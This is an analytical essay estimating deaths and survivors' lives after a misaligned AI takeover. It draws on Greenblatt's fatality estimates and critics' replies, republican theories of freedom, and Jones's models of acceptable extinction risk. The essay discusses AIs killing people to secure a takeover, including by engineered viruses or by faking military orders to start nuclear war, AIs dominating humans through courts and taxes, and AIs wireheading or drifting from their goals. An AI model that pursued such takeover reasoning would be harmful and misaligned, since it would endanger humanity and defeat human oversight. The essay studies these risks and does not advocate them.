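AIs could also take people's property without openly breaking the rule. Salib and Goldstein consider whether human governments might tax AIs so heavily that their property rights became worthless. AIs in charge of the law could do the same to humans, perhaps with a land tax on everyone that only AIs could afford. Salib and Goldstein note that few governments tax foreign companies this heavily, because they would lose the benefits of trade. AIs would have no such benefits to lose if humans had nothing to sell.

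People would need an enforceable right not to have their surroundings made unlivable, because owning a house does not stop someone else's factories from heating the oceans. To enforce it, the AIs running the courts would have to limit their own industry for the sake of people who owned a tiny part of the economy.

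## How likely survival is after a takeover

An AI might have good reason to leave people alone once it is secure, such as a rule against robbery, a friendly buyer who wants them alive or a trace of kindness, but still kill billions of them before then. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt estimates the deaths from each cause separately. He concludes that about half of the people now alive would die if a misaligned AI took over, and he puts the chance of extinction at about one in four.

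### Killing to win

An AI willing to delay its factories by a month to keep people alive probably wouldn't accept a noticeably lower chance of winning to do so. The number of deaths in a takeover therefore depends mostly on how much the AI would gain by killing people. Greenblatt thinks the takeover could kill most people or almost no one, and that a weaker AI would probably kill more because it would find it harder to ensure that it won without killing them. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano adds that a weak AI might threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out its threats.

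One of Greenblatt's commenters thought that almost any AI that still had to worry about humanity would benefit from killing nearly everyone. An engineered virus would remove most of the danger of a counterattack at once, though the AI would first need enough robots to manage without people. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* argues that a transformative AI that suddenly killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself too. The danger of this kind of killing is therefore greatest after the AI stops depending on people but before it is so strong that they can't threaten it.

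Greenblatt finds it somewhat reassuring that coups typically kill only a small fraction of a country's people. But coup leaders usually need people to rule, and one critic added that even a regime living off mineral wealth has to worry that a massacre would bring sanctions. An AI that didn't need to trade with anyone would have neither reason to hold back. Greenblatt's point that early killing could provoke a stronger response is more persuasive. He says that even the killing at the end of *AI 2027* hardly affected the AI's chances. An AI might also need human allies for a while. He also questions how much an AI would gain by killing 90 per cent of people instead of 30 per cent. This is reason to doubt that a takeover would cause extinction, but an AI that stopped at 30 per cent would still have killed more than two billion people.

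Another commenter worried that an AI could start a nuclear war by breaking into military software or faking orders, then rebuild with whatever robots survived. Competition would make this more tempting, because an AI that waited for a safer plan might lose to a rival. Greenblatt guessed that the initial exchange would kill fewer than a billion people and that the whole war, including nuclear winter, would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity. The commenter accepted that their information was out of date.

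AIs that try to take over and fail could also kill many people. Starting a pandemic might not help most of them, but the more AIs there are in different situations, the more likely it is to help at least one. Greenblatt includes these deaths in his estimate for the takeover. He points out that stopping such attempts could save many lives even if another AI eventually took over.

### Greenblatt's estimate

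Greenblatt starts with industrial expansion, which would kill everyone if the AI had no reason to prevent it. He puts the chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85 per cent, counting both its own preferences and trade. He thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough, because the AI was impatient, was racing rivals or never got round to acting on it. This gives

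0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

which he rounds to 70 per cent. He also sees perhaps a 30 per cent chance of a large motive, meaning that the AI would give up more than a thousandth of its resources. An AI like that would usually protect people even if doing so slowed it down considerably, so he lowers the 20 per cent to 15 per cent. The result is then 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72 per cent. He adds a little for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, which leaves about a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity.

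Everyone dies in 15 of those 25 percentage points. Greenblatt adds about seven points of expected deaths from the other ten, and another seven from cases in which expansion kills a smaller fraction of people. This brings the expected share of people killed by expansion to about 30 per cent.

He also gives an 8 per cent chance that the AI kills many people because it wants to do something to them that amounts to killing them. If expansion doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of people.

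| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people killed |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 30% |
| Something the AI wants to do to people | 4% | At most 8% |
| The takeover, including failed attempts | 5% | 25% |

If the three causes were independent, the chance of avoiding extinction from all of them would be 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or 78 per cent. Greenblatt rounds the remaining 22 per cent up to 25 per cent. In the 75 per cent of cases where humanity survives, he estimates that about 35 per cent of people die. The expected share of people killed is therefore

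0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

A shorter calculation gives nearly the same answer. If 70 per cent of people survive expansion, 75 per cent survive the takeover and 92 per cent escape whatever else the AI might want to do to them, then

survival share ≈ 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.92 ≈ 0.48

In this version, even if every AI had a small motive and it always worked, the survival share would be only 0.69. Nobody would die from industrial expansion, but about three in ten people would die from the other two causes.

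In the comments, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that expansion kills most people, or does something similarly bad to them, from 25 to perhaps 35 per cent. He also put the chance of something "effectively like extinction" at perhaps 25 per cent, but did not make clear whether he meant from expansion alone or from all causes. If he meant expansion alone, the overall chance of extinction would rise to nearly a third. He did not give a new figure for total deaths, but if expansion killed ten percentage points more people, the survival share would fall to about 0.41.

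### Why other people expect more deaths

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI that took over would almost certainly kill everyone, although in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* they say the title isn't meant to express complete certainty. They compare the title to shouting "you'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. They expect AIs not to care about people, though Soares told Christiano he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. He expects such an AI to build an optimised imitation of humans, which he counts as killing everyone. His disagreement with Greenblatt may therefore be more about whether a faint preference concerning humans would protect the people who already exist than about whether an AI would have one.

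A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* on Redwood Research's site accepted Greenblatt's reasoning but put the chance of any motive to keep humans alive at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, rather than 85. The reader gave about 1 per cent to the AI's own preferences, because an AI that developers had managed to make care about people properly probably wouldn't have taken over. This is a good reason to lower the estimate for care, but a takeover is much weaker evidence about whether anyone would trade for human survival. For trade, the reader gave 1 per cent to humans in other branches and 5 to 10 per cent to aliens, who would have to want these particular humans to survive rather than be just as happy with a trillion happy beings somewhere else.

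Christiano said he could understand putting the chance that an AI cares slightly about humans as low as 50 per cent, but not as low as 10. He thought a takeover had about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people. This sounds similar to Greenblatt's estimate, but Christiano expects war between AIs to be the most likely reason humanity would die. If he is right, an AI caring slightly about humans would help less than Greenblatt supposes, and preventing conflict between AIs would save more lives.

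The commenter who compared peaches with apples thought Greenblatt's 20 per cent should be 80 per cent, because a small motive usually wouldn't be enough. But Greenblatt counts only motives for which an AI would give up resources, so the objection applies to his 85 per cent instead. Either way, if small motives failed four times out of five, only about 40 per cent of people would survive expansion, most of them because the AI had a large motive.

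Levin disagrees about something else. He expects an AI to kill either very few people or nearly everyone, and compares this with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few crashes are violent enough to kill some passengers but gentle enough to spare the rest. He also argues that hospitals, armies and supply chains keep deaths low until they fail, after which deaths rise suddenly. He gives these probabilities for the future as a whole:

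| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny remnant kept as if in a zoo | 29% |
| AI kills between 1% and 99% of people | 8% |
| AI kills fewer than 1% | 63% |

Levin says this implies that a takeover would kill about 89 per cent of humanity in expectation. He doesn't show the calculation, but it matches (29 + 4) / 37, which assumes that the middle cases kill half of humanity on average and that an AI never takes over without killing at least 1 per cent of people. If takeovers with hardly any deaths made up ten of the 63 percentage points, the figure would be 33 / 47, or 70 per cent. So the estimate depends on how often an AI could take over with hardly any deaths, as well as on how deadly the other takeovers would be.

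One respondent to *Quick polls on AGI doom* on the EA Forum also thought that intermediate outcomes were unstable, arguing that people who were powerless, worthless and in the way would end up dead. This is right if they stay in the way, but an AI with complete control could move or guard them, so they might be in its way only briefly.

### What the figures are worth

All these figures are judgements about something that has never happened. One reader of Greenblatt's notes doubted that anyone knew enough to put a number on the question. Greenblatt's own numbers have varied considerably. Replying to Soares's post in 2023, he gave a 50 per cent chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people. He later said it felt more like a third, then edited the original comment to say 20 per cent. In the discussion of his notes, he put the chance that an AI would care enough to spare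 people at 35 per cent in one reply and above 50 per cent in another.

The inputs also depend on one another. Alongside the 35 per cent for care, Greenblatt gave 75 per cent for trade. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.65 × 0.25 ≈ 0.84

which is close to his original 85 per cent. But the 75 per cent assumed that the AI cared about acausal trade and that nobody was paying more for a different outcome. If that were true only two times in three, the chance of trade would be 50 per cent and the chance of at least one motive about 67 per cent.

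Greenblatt also agreed that care and trade are correlated. He said that if humans who thought about it carefully wouldn't bother to rescue other humans, that would be evidence against both kind AIs and generous buyers. The overlap itself matters little, because even if every AI that cared could also trade, the chance of at least one motive would still be 75 per cent. The bigger problem is that both estimates could be too high for the same reason. If kindness were rare enough to lower the chance of care to 10 per cent and of trade to 25 per cent, the chance of at least one would be only about a third.

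Another kind of correlation makes survival slightly more likely. An AI with a large motive to keep people alive would probably kill fewer of them while taking over, so the same AIs would tend to spare people at both stages. Suppose AIs with large motives kill only 5 per cent of people during the takeover and nobody through expansion, while the averages across all AIs stay the same. The survival share then rises from 0.48 to about 0.51.

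The definition of death can make a larger difference. Greenblatt attributed a good part of his revision to uncertainty about what counts as extinction. If an AI forcibly uploaded half of the people it spared, someone who counts that as death would halve the survival share. Greenblatt thinks forced uploading would be much less common than that.

Public estimates of the danger from AI are even harder to compare, because they often combine the chance of a takeover with the chance of dying in one. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Assuming takeovers were the only cause of extinction, the chance of a takeover would equal his estimate if every takeover killed everyone, but would be four times as high, at more than 40 per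 cent, if only a quarter did.

Some estimates don't separate AI takeover from other disasters. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 20 per cent chance that the first AIs humans can no longer stop will want to eliminate them. If they don't, he gives a 30 per cent chance that something else permanently limits humanity's potential, which amounts to 24 per cent of all futures. Those outcomes include human dictatorships and nuclear wars as well as partly misaligned AIs, so the figure doesn't show how many people would survive an AI takeover.

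People also disagree about what "doom" means. In the EA Forum polls, about 80 per cent of 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. The median estimates were a 15 per cent chance of mass deaths from advanced AI and a 15 per cent chance of disempowerment without mass deaths, though at most seven people answered the question about disempowerment. Someone who held both estimates could put the chance of doom at 15 or 30 per cent, depending on whether they counted disempowerment.

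### The survival share

The table shows how the survival share changes with the disputed inputs. Like the short calculation, each row assumes that 92 per cent of people escape anything else the AI might want to do to them.

| Assumption | Survive expansion | Survive takeover | Survival share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's original figures | 70% | 75% | 0.48 |
| Expansion kills ten percentage points more | 60% | 75% | 0.41 |
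| Small motives fail four times in five | 40% | 75% | 0.28 |
| Only one AI in eight has any motive | 10% | 75% | 0.07 |
| The takeover kills three quarters of people | 70% | 25% | 0.16 |
| Nobody dies from expansion | 100% | 75% | 0.69 |
| Nobody dies in the takeover | 70% | 100% | 0.64 |

A survival share of 0.5 is a reasonable central value for illustration because it rounds Greenblatt's original estimate. It is somewhat optimistic given his revision, and much too optimistic if most of his critics are right. A share of zero represents the view of Yudkowsky and Soares. A more optimistic share is 0.75, which assumes that a quarter of takeovers kill everyone, as Greenblatt estimates, and the rest kill nobody. That is higher than any figure in the table, so it requires both a takeover that kills few people and an AI that nearly always protects people from its industry.

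Greenblatt's estimate of deaths includes those from failed takeover attempts before the successful one. Excluding them would raise the survival share slightly, but he doesn't estimate them separately.

An expected survival share of 0.5 could mean that half of humanity dies in every takeover, or that half of takeovers kill everyone and the rest kill no one. A randomly chosen person has a 50% chance of dying in both cases, but humanity is certain to continue in the first and has only a 50% chance of continuing in the second.

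## How the survivors would live

A person who survived an AI takeover might be richer than anyone alive today but never allowed to leave home. Another might farm a small plot that the AI ignored, a week's walk from the nearest doctor. Rich countries today tend to be safe and free as well, but a misaligned AI could give people wealth, safety or freedom without the other two.

### Energy and wealth

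About 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach Earth, which Ord rounds up to 2 × 10¹⁷. Divided among eight billion people, that is

(1.7 × 10¹⁷) / (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 21 million watts each

People now use about 1,500 watts each, based on Ord's total of 12 trillion watts for humanity, and the average American uses roughly 10,000. Supplying everyone at the American rate would take 80 trillion watts, which is about one part in 2,000 of the sunlight reaching Earth and one part in 5 trillion of the Sun's output.

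Sunlight alone would not make the survivors rich, since people already have it and most of them are not rich. The AI would also have to give them the machines that turn sunlight into useful things, or let them build their own. It would have to share its medicine too, which depends much more on knowledge than on energy.

Waste heat would also limit how much energy people could use on Earth. If the AI beamed down a million watts per person from space, the waste heat would be about 16 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, roughly four times the extra heating from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

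Energy use is a poor measure of living standards in a sealed shelter, because crops there have to grow under lamps. If 1 per cent of the electricity ends up as food, growing a plain diet for one person, whose body runs on 100 watts, takes 10,000 watts of lighting. That is as much power as the average American uses for everything.

### How the AI's motive sets the standard of living

Even if the AI cares slightly about people, as in Christiano's argument, the survivors might not live in a small utopia. A trillionth of the stars within reach is about two billion, or one for every four people. But the AI might lose that trillionth by slowing its expansion to keep people alive, and give them nothing more.

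If the AI cared about what people wanted, it would be odd for it to do no more than keep Earth livable. A month's delay to do that would already have lost it some 25 billion stars, while making everyone as rich as an American would take only a fifth of a trillionth of one star's energy.

This reasoning doesn't apply to an AI that spared people because it had a rule against killing, or because it wanted humans to exist. Poor humans would satisfy either motive just as well as rich ones. The AI might also have a stronger wish that conflicted with making people rich, such as wanting them to stay as its training texts described them.

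If the AI kept people alive for a buyer, they would live however the buyer had specified. Matolcsi's buyers want people to live freely on Earth. A collector might instead want authentic humans of the 2020s, with their illnesses, and pay less if the AI had cured them.

Under a convention that protected property, people's incomes would depend on what they owned. If the economy grew to 100 times its present size and humans received a tenth of the income, all of it from property, the average person's income would be ten times what it is today. But if the poorer half of humanity owned 2 per cent of human wealth, about its share now, its average income would be 0.4 times today's mean for all people.

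The motive that leads an AI to protect people most reliably may not be the one that makes them richest. For example, an AI could obey a rule against theft for centuries while some of the people the rule protected starved.

### How long people would live

The AI could greatly lengthen people's lives with its medicine, or shorten them by cutting off supplies that hospitals now need. A rough formula for comparing these cases is that a person with the same chance m of dying every year lives another 1/m years on average. Growiec and Prettner use this formula to calculate how long humanity would last under a constant risk of extinction.

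People alive today have roughly 45 years left on average, which corresponds to an annual risk of death of about 2.2 per cent. For a healthy young adult in a rich country, the risk is closer to 1 in 2,000. If the AI's medicine kept everyone in that condition, they would live another 2,000 years on average. With very little medicine, people might have only 30 years left.

These figures assume that the AI goes on protecting people. Suppose that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that it stops and everyone dies. That adds 0.01 to m:

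| Medicine | Years left if the AI is reliable | Years left with the extra 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Very little | 30 | 23 |
| Today's | 45 | 31 |
| Ageing cured | 2,000 | 95 |

The extra risk shortens lives by 14 years for people with today's medicine and by more than 1,900 years for people who no longer age. Once the AI had cured ageing, people's lifespans would depend more on its reliability than on anything else it did for them.

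People might also kill one another. Murderers now kill about 1 person in 17,000 each year, far fewer than die of disease. An AI would probably confiscate missiles and other heavy weapons to protect itself, which could end large wars. It would have less reason to stop a man from stabbing his neighbour. Shulman's idea of giving each person several AI guards would prevent such crimes only if the guards also had to protect people from each other. People in a crowded shelter short of food might be in more danger from one another than they are today if the AI did nothing but keep the air running.

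### If the AI changed or stopped working

Growiec and Prettner point out that an AI's goals may change. It might reinterpret them as it learned more, or build a successor that understood them differently. Their argument concerns an AI that starts out aligned with people, but one that cared only slightly about people could lose that care in the same way. People would probably get no warning and could do nothing about it.

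A new invention could endanger the survivors as much as a change in the AI's goals. Growiec and Prettner describe an AI that places no value on something people need, but that may at first have to supply it in order to make the goods it does value. People then live normally until the AI finds a way to make those goods without supplying what people need. A misaligned AI might similarly keep people alive to study their behaviour, but have no use for them once it could simulate them well enough.

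The AI might also stop working. Growiec and Prettner suggest it could modify itself to receive unlimited reward without doing anything, or switch itself off because it expected its future to be worse than nothing. By then, people would no longer understand the technology around them, and factories that only the AI could run would have replaced the ones people used to operate. People would have to rebuild with their own labour, perhaps from a primitive level and in the middle of violent conflict. Growiec and Prettner leave open whether humanity would survive.

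If the AI were gone, what happened to the survivors would depend on how they had been living. In a sealed shelter, they would run out of breathable air. In a city where robots grew and delivered all the food, most people would probably starve before they learned to farm. A poor community that grew its own crops and repaired its own pumps might lose very little. The AI could reduce the danger for everyone by storing seeds, simple tools and manuals beforehand, but only if it cared what happened to people after it was gone.

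If the AI in charge failed and there were others, one of them might take over. It might keep the machines running, or it might treat the people as part of the property left behind.

### Safety that depends on someone's will

In the republican tradition of political philosophy, you are free only if nobody dominates you, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere in your life as they please. Republicans therefore count a person as free if she is protected by a law and a court that enforces it, but not if she is safe only because the man who could hurt her has no wish to, even if harm is equally unlikely in both cases. Philip Pettit, who has done the most to develop this idea, says in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024) that freedom rules out being subject even to someone benevolent.

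The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the example of a slave whose master leaves him alone. On the ordinary view that freedom means not being interfered with, this slave is quite free, and he becomes freer as he learns to keep his master in a good mood. Many people find that absurd. Another example is a colony that an empire has little interest in governing. After independence, the colonists' own government may pass more laws than the empire did, but most people would say the colonists had gained freedom.

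People living under an indifferent AI would probably most resemble a neglected colony. Joseph Priestley wrote that if England could make the American colonists pay one penny, it could make them pay their last. Likewise, an AI that had taken only the oceans could take the land whenever it found a use for it.

A master can control people without ever interfering with them. *Digital Domination* (2025) observes that a slave will do what he thinks his master wants because he expects to be punished if he doesn't. People living under an AI they didn't understand might restrict themselves much more than it required, giving up scientific research, public protest and travel in case one of these annoyed it.

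Critics object that domination is just an obscure name for insecurity. If two people have the same 1 per cent chance of being killed, they lose the same number of years whether or not the danger comes from a master. Republican theorists answer that a kind master still has a master's power, and that the remedy is to reduce that power rather than improve his character. The critics are right for estimating how long survivors would live. But a mortality figure leaves out some losses that the republican account includes, such as the fear of offending the AI and the lack of anyone to appeal to if it changes.

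### Could anything give people rights?

How far the AI dominated people would depend partly on why it had spared them. If it cared about them slightly, they would depend entirely on it continuing to care. If many AIs shared a convention of sparing people, people might have something more like a right, because the other AIs would act against any AI that broke the convention.

Republicans disagree about whether this would be enough. Some say power stops being arbitrary when reliable, commonly known rules constrain it. By that standard, people could be fairly free under laws AIs made and enforced. Others say that people must control the power themselves. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only with 24 hours' notice, even if she begs for it sooner. Bob doesn't dominate her when he refuses, because he is following her instructions.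 Survivors of a takeover would not have given the AI any such instructions.

Matolcsi's trade would do more to limit the AI's power, since the AI would have to rewrite its own code so that it could never harm people. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024) describes the philosopher Robert Sparrow's view that human freedom would require an AI that could not act against humanity's interests. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such a superintelligence. An AI might be able to impose this limit on itself, but the people it protected would have to take its word that it had done so.

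Even a court where people could challenge the AI might be of little use. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. People can't contest an arbitrary decision if they can't tell which decisions are arbitrary. Rost considers a superintelligence with limited powers and finds that it fails four of six tests of good government. Better institutions might fix two of the failures, but not the problem of domination, because the gap in ability would be permanent. An AI that had seized power would be even harder to hold to account.

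Luck replies to Sparrow that domination isn't always bad. Parents dominate their children, and children free of all such power would be worse off. He also imagines a decadent future humanity deciding to wipe out every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. An AI that could overrule people would stop them, and he thinks that would make the future better.

Luck's defence covers only an AI that interferes for the right reasons, and he isn't confident that even a friendly one would. A misaligned AI might do some good by preventing people from making a plague they could use against it. But it would, for the same reason, prevent them from building an aligned AI.

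### What freedom would be left

Whatever the AI's motive, people would lose their say over the long-term future and their ability to build an AI that could challenge the one in charge. The AI would probably also restrict advanced computer chips, some kinds of biology and independent space travel. It would have to monitor people to enforce those limits.

Losing control over the future might not change most people's daily lives much, because one person among eight billion already has almost no control over it. But people as a group can now change how they live by voting, striking or rebelling. Under the AI, they might all agree that the air was too hot and still be unable to do anything about it. Some would also mind that humanity would never achieve what they had hoped for it, even if their own lives were comfortable.

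People could keep many other freedoms, such as choosing their friends, religion and work, bringing up children, and running their own schools and courts. Rost discusses two reasons for leaving decisions to local communities. The first is that the lowest level of government able to do a job well should do it, which gives people little protection against a superintelligence that could do every job better. The second is that self-government is valuable even when someone else would govern more efficiently. To leave these decisions to people, an AI would have to accept that they valued self-government for its own sake, or have no interest in how they ran their affairs.

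An indifferent AI might interfere less with the survivors than one with strong views about how humans should live. It would also provide less for them, and it might not intervene if a local warlord seized power.

Long lives would conflict with the freedom to have children. About 130 million babies are now born each year. At that rate, a population of eight billion would double in about 60 years if nobody died. An AI that had set aside a fixed amount of space or energy for humans would eventually have to limit births, give people more, or let them grow poorer. People who still died at today's ages might remain free to have children even if people who didn't age had lost that freedom.

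### Pets, zoo animals and trees

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Luck quotes Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak as looking forward to being a pet, because a family pet always has someone to take care of it. The comparison is useful because pet owners often love their animals and still override what the animals want. Owners have their pets neutered, decide whom they live with, and choose when to put them down.

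Zookeepers may care more about a species than about any one animal. Many mammals are safer and live longer in zoos than in the wild, but they have less freedom. In 2014 Copenhagen Zoo killed a healthy young giraffe called Marius because the breeding programme already had enough animals with similar genes. An AI that valued humanity in this way might look after people well and still decide who could have children, or kill those it considered surplus.

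An AI might care for people the way a gardener cares for trees. Gardeners who love their trees still prune them, move them and cut some down so that the others grow better, and it would make no sense to ask the trees for permission. The AI might see people's stated wishes as equally irrelevant to whether it was treating them well, so it could believe it was caring for them even while everyone begged it to stop.

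Christiano's kind of care would avoid this, because it means wanting weak creatures to get what they want. But an AI might decide that it understood people's real wishes better than they did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Isaiah Berlin's warning about rulers who coerce people and claim that those people have, in some deeper sense, chosen what is forced on them. A superintelligence could make that claim more convincingly than any human ruler, and the claim might sometimes be true.

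Care can also go wrong when the AI's idea of what people enjoy is too broad. Growiec and Prettner mention a new, addictive drug that fills people with bliss and kills them. A milder version might leave people alive and content but uninterested in anything else. Greenblatt would count those people as dead, but would count people as survivors even if the AI picked their homes, partners and diets. The survivors in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* therefore include some who live much as pets do.

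### How much freedom matters to well-being

Surveys give some idea of how much people would mind losing control over their lives. The World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings* records an analysis by Paolo Verme of 267,870 adults in 74 countries between 1981 and 2004. Interviewers asked them to rate, from 1 to 10, how much freedom of choice and control they had over how their lives turned out. The coefficient linking these ratings to life satisfaction was 0.36 in an ordered logit, a statistical model for ranked answers. Each extra point of felt freedom therefore multiplied the odds of being above any given level of satisfaction by

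e^0.36 ≈ 1.43

Suppose half of a population rates their life satisfaction at 7 or more, and then everyone's felt freedom drops by four points. If felt freedom causes satisfaction, the odds of such a rating fall from 1 to e^(−1.44), about 0.24, so 19 per cent of people still give one. Verme found that felt freedom predicted life satisfaction better than health, employment, income, marriage or religion.

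Researchers who compared countries reached a similar conclusion. Their meta-analysis, summarised in Victoria University of Wellington's *Money, Autonomy & Happiness*, pooled the results of many studies and found that autonomy had a larger and more consistent effect on well-being than money. Money seemed to help mainly by giving people more autonomy. If that is right, wealth would do less for people under an AI that didn't let them decide how to use it.

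Autonomy also seems to matter more to people who are already well off. Aalto University's *Having autonomy in your life is more important in wealthier countries* describes a study of nearly 100,000 people in 66 countries, interviewed between 2017 and 2023, which found a stronger link between autonomy and well-being in richer countries. In The Brighter Side of News' *Why freedom of choice feels more powerful in wealthy nations*, one of the researchers suggests that people in poorer countries may have more pressing concerns. People in a shelter might likewise worry first about food and air, while rich people under an AI would miss their autonomy more.

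None of this evidence rules out that people feel more in control because they are happy, in which case taking away their control would do less harm than the coefficient implies. The interviewers asked about control over one's own life, not political power, so someone with no vote could still give a 9.

People with almost no say in government can rate their lives as highly as Americans do. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) reports how people in 147 countries and territories rated their lives from 0 to 10 between 2023 and 2025. The averages were 6.821 in the United Arab Emirates, 6.817 in Saudi Arabia and 6.816 in the United States. Ordinary people in the first two countries can't vote their rulers out.

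But these comparisons don't isolate the effect of politics. Costa Rica, a democracy much poorer than any of the three, averaged 7.439. Afghanistan, where people are poor and the government closely restricts daily life, came last with 1.446. Gulf monarchs also need foreign workers and investors, who can leave if conditions get bad enough, but nobody could leave a world that the AI controlled.

The surveys suggest that losing political power might lower people's satisfaction only a little, as long as they still controlled their daily lives. Losing that control as well would probably lower it a lot. It is harder to guess how people would feel about living at the mercy of something that had killed half of humanity. Growiec and Prettner include loss of purpose and weakened social ties among the slow dangers of a world run by AI. Both might be worst for the generation that remembered the takeover,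 since its grandchildren would have known nothing else.

### Three possible lives

To compare these outcomes, it helps to imagine three lives in some detail.

In the shelter scenario, the AI has taken the planet for its industry and moved people into sealed habitats. They eat food grown under lamps and have a few basic drugs. They can choose their friends and how to pass the time, but the AI controls the air, the food and the doors. This could follow from a weak preference for keeping humans alive, or from a buyer who wanted only living specimens.

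The reserve is a large piece of Earth that the AI has promised not to use. Four billion people living as densely as people in Bangladesh would need about three million square kilometres, an area slightly smaller than India, plus land for mines and forests. The AI limits its industry elsewhere so that the climate stays tolerable. People have ordinary farms, hospitals and governments but no advanced computers, and are about as well off as the average person today. An AI might leave people like this if it respected boundaries or if it wanted Matolcsi's reward.

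Rich but powerless people have everything that money can buy from an AI. The AI has cured ageing, its machines do all the work, and it decides how many children people may have. People can study, travel within limits and argue about politics, but none of their decisions bind the AI. They might live this way if the AI cared about what people wanted, or if a property convention protected large fortunes.

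The table puts rough numbers on these lives. They are assumptions, chosen to fit the examples above.

| | Shelter | Reserve | Rich but powerless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption compared with today's world average | A tenth | The same | Ten times |
| Years left if the AI is reliable | 30 | 45 | 2,000 |
| Yearly chance that people die because the AI changes or fails | 1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Years left after counting that risk | 23 | 37 | 95 |
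| Control over daily life | Little | About as much as today | A lot, except over births |
| Self-government | Almost none | Local | None that binds the AI |

The reserve has half the extra risk because its inhabitants could survive if the AI stopped working, though not if it turned against them. This independence would matter more if the AI were less reliable. If the extra risk were above about 4.3 per cent a year for rich but powerless people, and half that in the reserve, people would live longer in the reserve, even with today's medicine.

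## How economic models put a value on survival

A planner needs a single scale to compare life in a shelter or on a reserve with death, or with the future that a successful AI might bring. Governments already use such a scale to decide how much to spend on safer roads or cleaner air. The Stanford economist Charles Jones used it in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) to ask how large a chance of human extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. A catastrophe kills everyone in his models, but the scale works just as well for survivors.

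### A year of life in years of consumption

People often trade money against small risks of death, for example by taking dangerous jobs that pay more. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death. American government agencies use a similar figure. Jones divides this figure by the 40 years a 40-year-old might have left, which values each year at about $250,000. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

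Jones then gives every year of life a number, its utility, which depends on how much the person consumes. Death gets zero. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average, then

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the curvature of utility, and ū is a constant that makes life better than death. When γ is exactly 1, the second term becomes the natural logarithm of c. Jones sets ū so that an average American year comes out at 6, which gives a different formula for each curvature:

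| Curvature γ | Utility of a year | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 6 + ln c | None |
| 2 | 7 − 1/c | 7 |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 6.5 |

At γ = 2, doubling an average American's consumption raises utility from 6 to 6.5, and doubling it again raises utility to 6.75. Utility stays below 7 however much consumption grows. Under log utility, every doubling adds 0.69, so utility has no upper limit.

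### How much risk faster growth is worth

In Jones's first model, people can run a dangerous AI for as long as they like. Each year it raises consumption by 10 per cent and has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Jones says he made up the risk figures to illustrate the trade-off. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years of consumption, because the 10 per cent gain is ten times the 1 per cent risk. Today a year of life is worth six years of consumption, but that value rises as people get richer.

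Under log utility, the value of life, measured in years of consumption, rises slowly as people get richer. They should run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times as rich but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. At γ = 2 they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 per cent richer and would have taken a 4 per cent chance of extinction. If the AI were twice as dangerous, they should never switch it on, because running it would be worthwhile only while life was worth less than five years of consumption, and life is already worth six.

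The second model has a single gamble. If people build the AI, everyone dies at once with probability δ, and otherwise the economy grows faster from then on. A planner adds up the utility of all the years people will live, giving later years less weight. Building the AI and leaving it alone are equally good when the risk is

δ* = 1 − U(no AI) / U(AI)

where U(AI) is total welfare if the AI works. This δ* is the acceptable-risk threshold.

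Jones assumes that consumption grows by 2 per cent a year without AI and by 10 per cent with it. He discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, after allowing for births, and assumes that 1 per cent of people die each year. At γ = 2, total welfare for each person alive at the start is

U = 7 / 0.02 − 1 / (0.02 + g)

where g is the growth rate. This comes to 325 without AI and about 342 with it. All that extra growth adds only 5 per cent to welfare, so a 4.9 per cent chance of extinction cancels it out.

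| Curvature γ | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (near log) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth hardly raises the extinction risk people would accept, because they are already close to the maximum possible utility. Under log utility (γ = 1), unlimited wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds unappealing.

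The values in the last column are so much higher because the benefit of a longer life isn't capped in the way the benefit of wealth is. Halving mortality doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, which raises the first term in the formula for γ = 2 from 350 to 467. No amount of wealth could take the total above 350. A planner who would refuse a 10 per cent chance of extinction in exchange for wealth would therefore accept the same risk in exchange for a cure for ageing.

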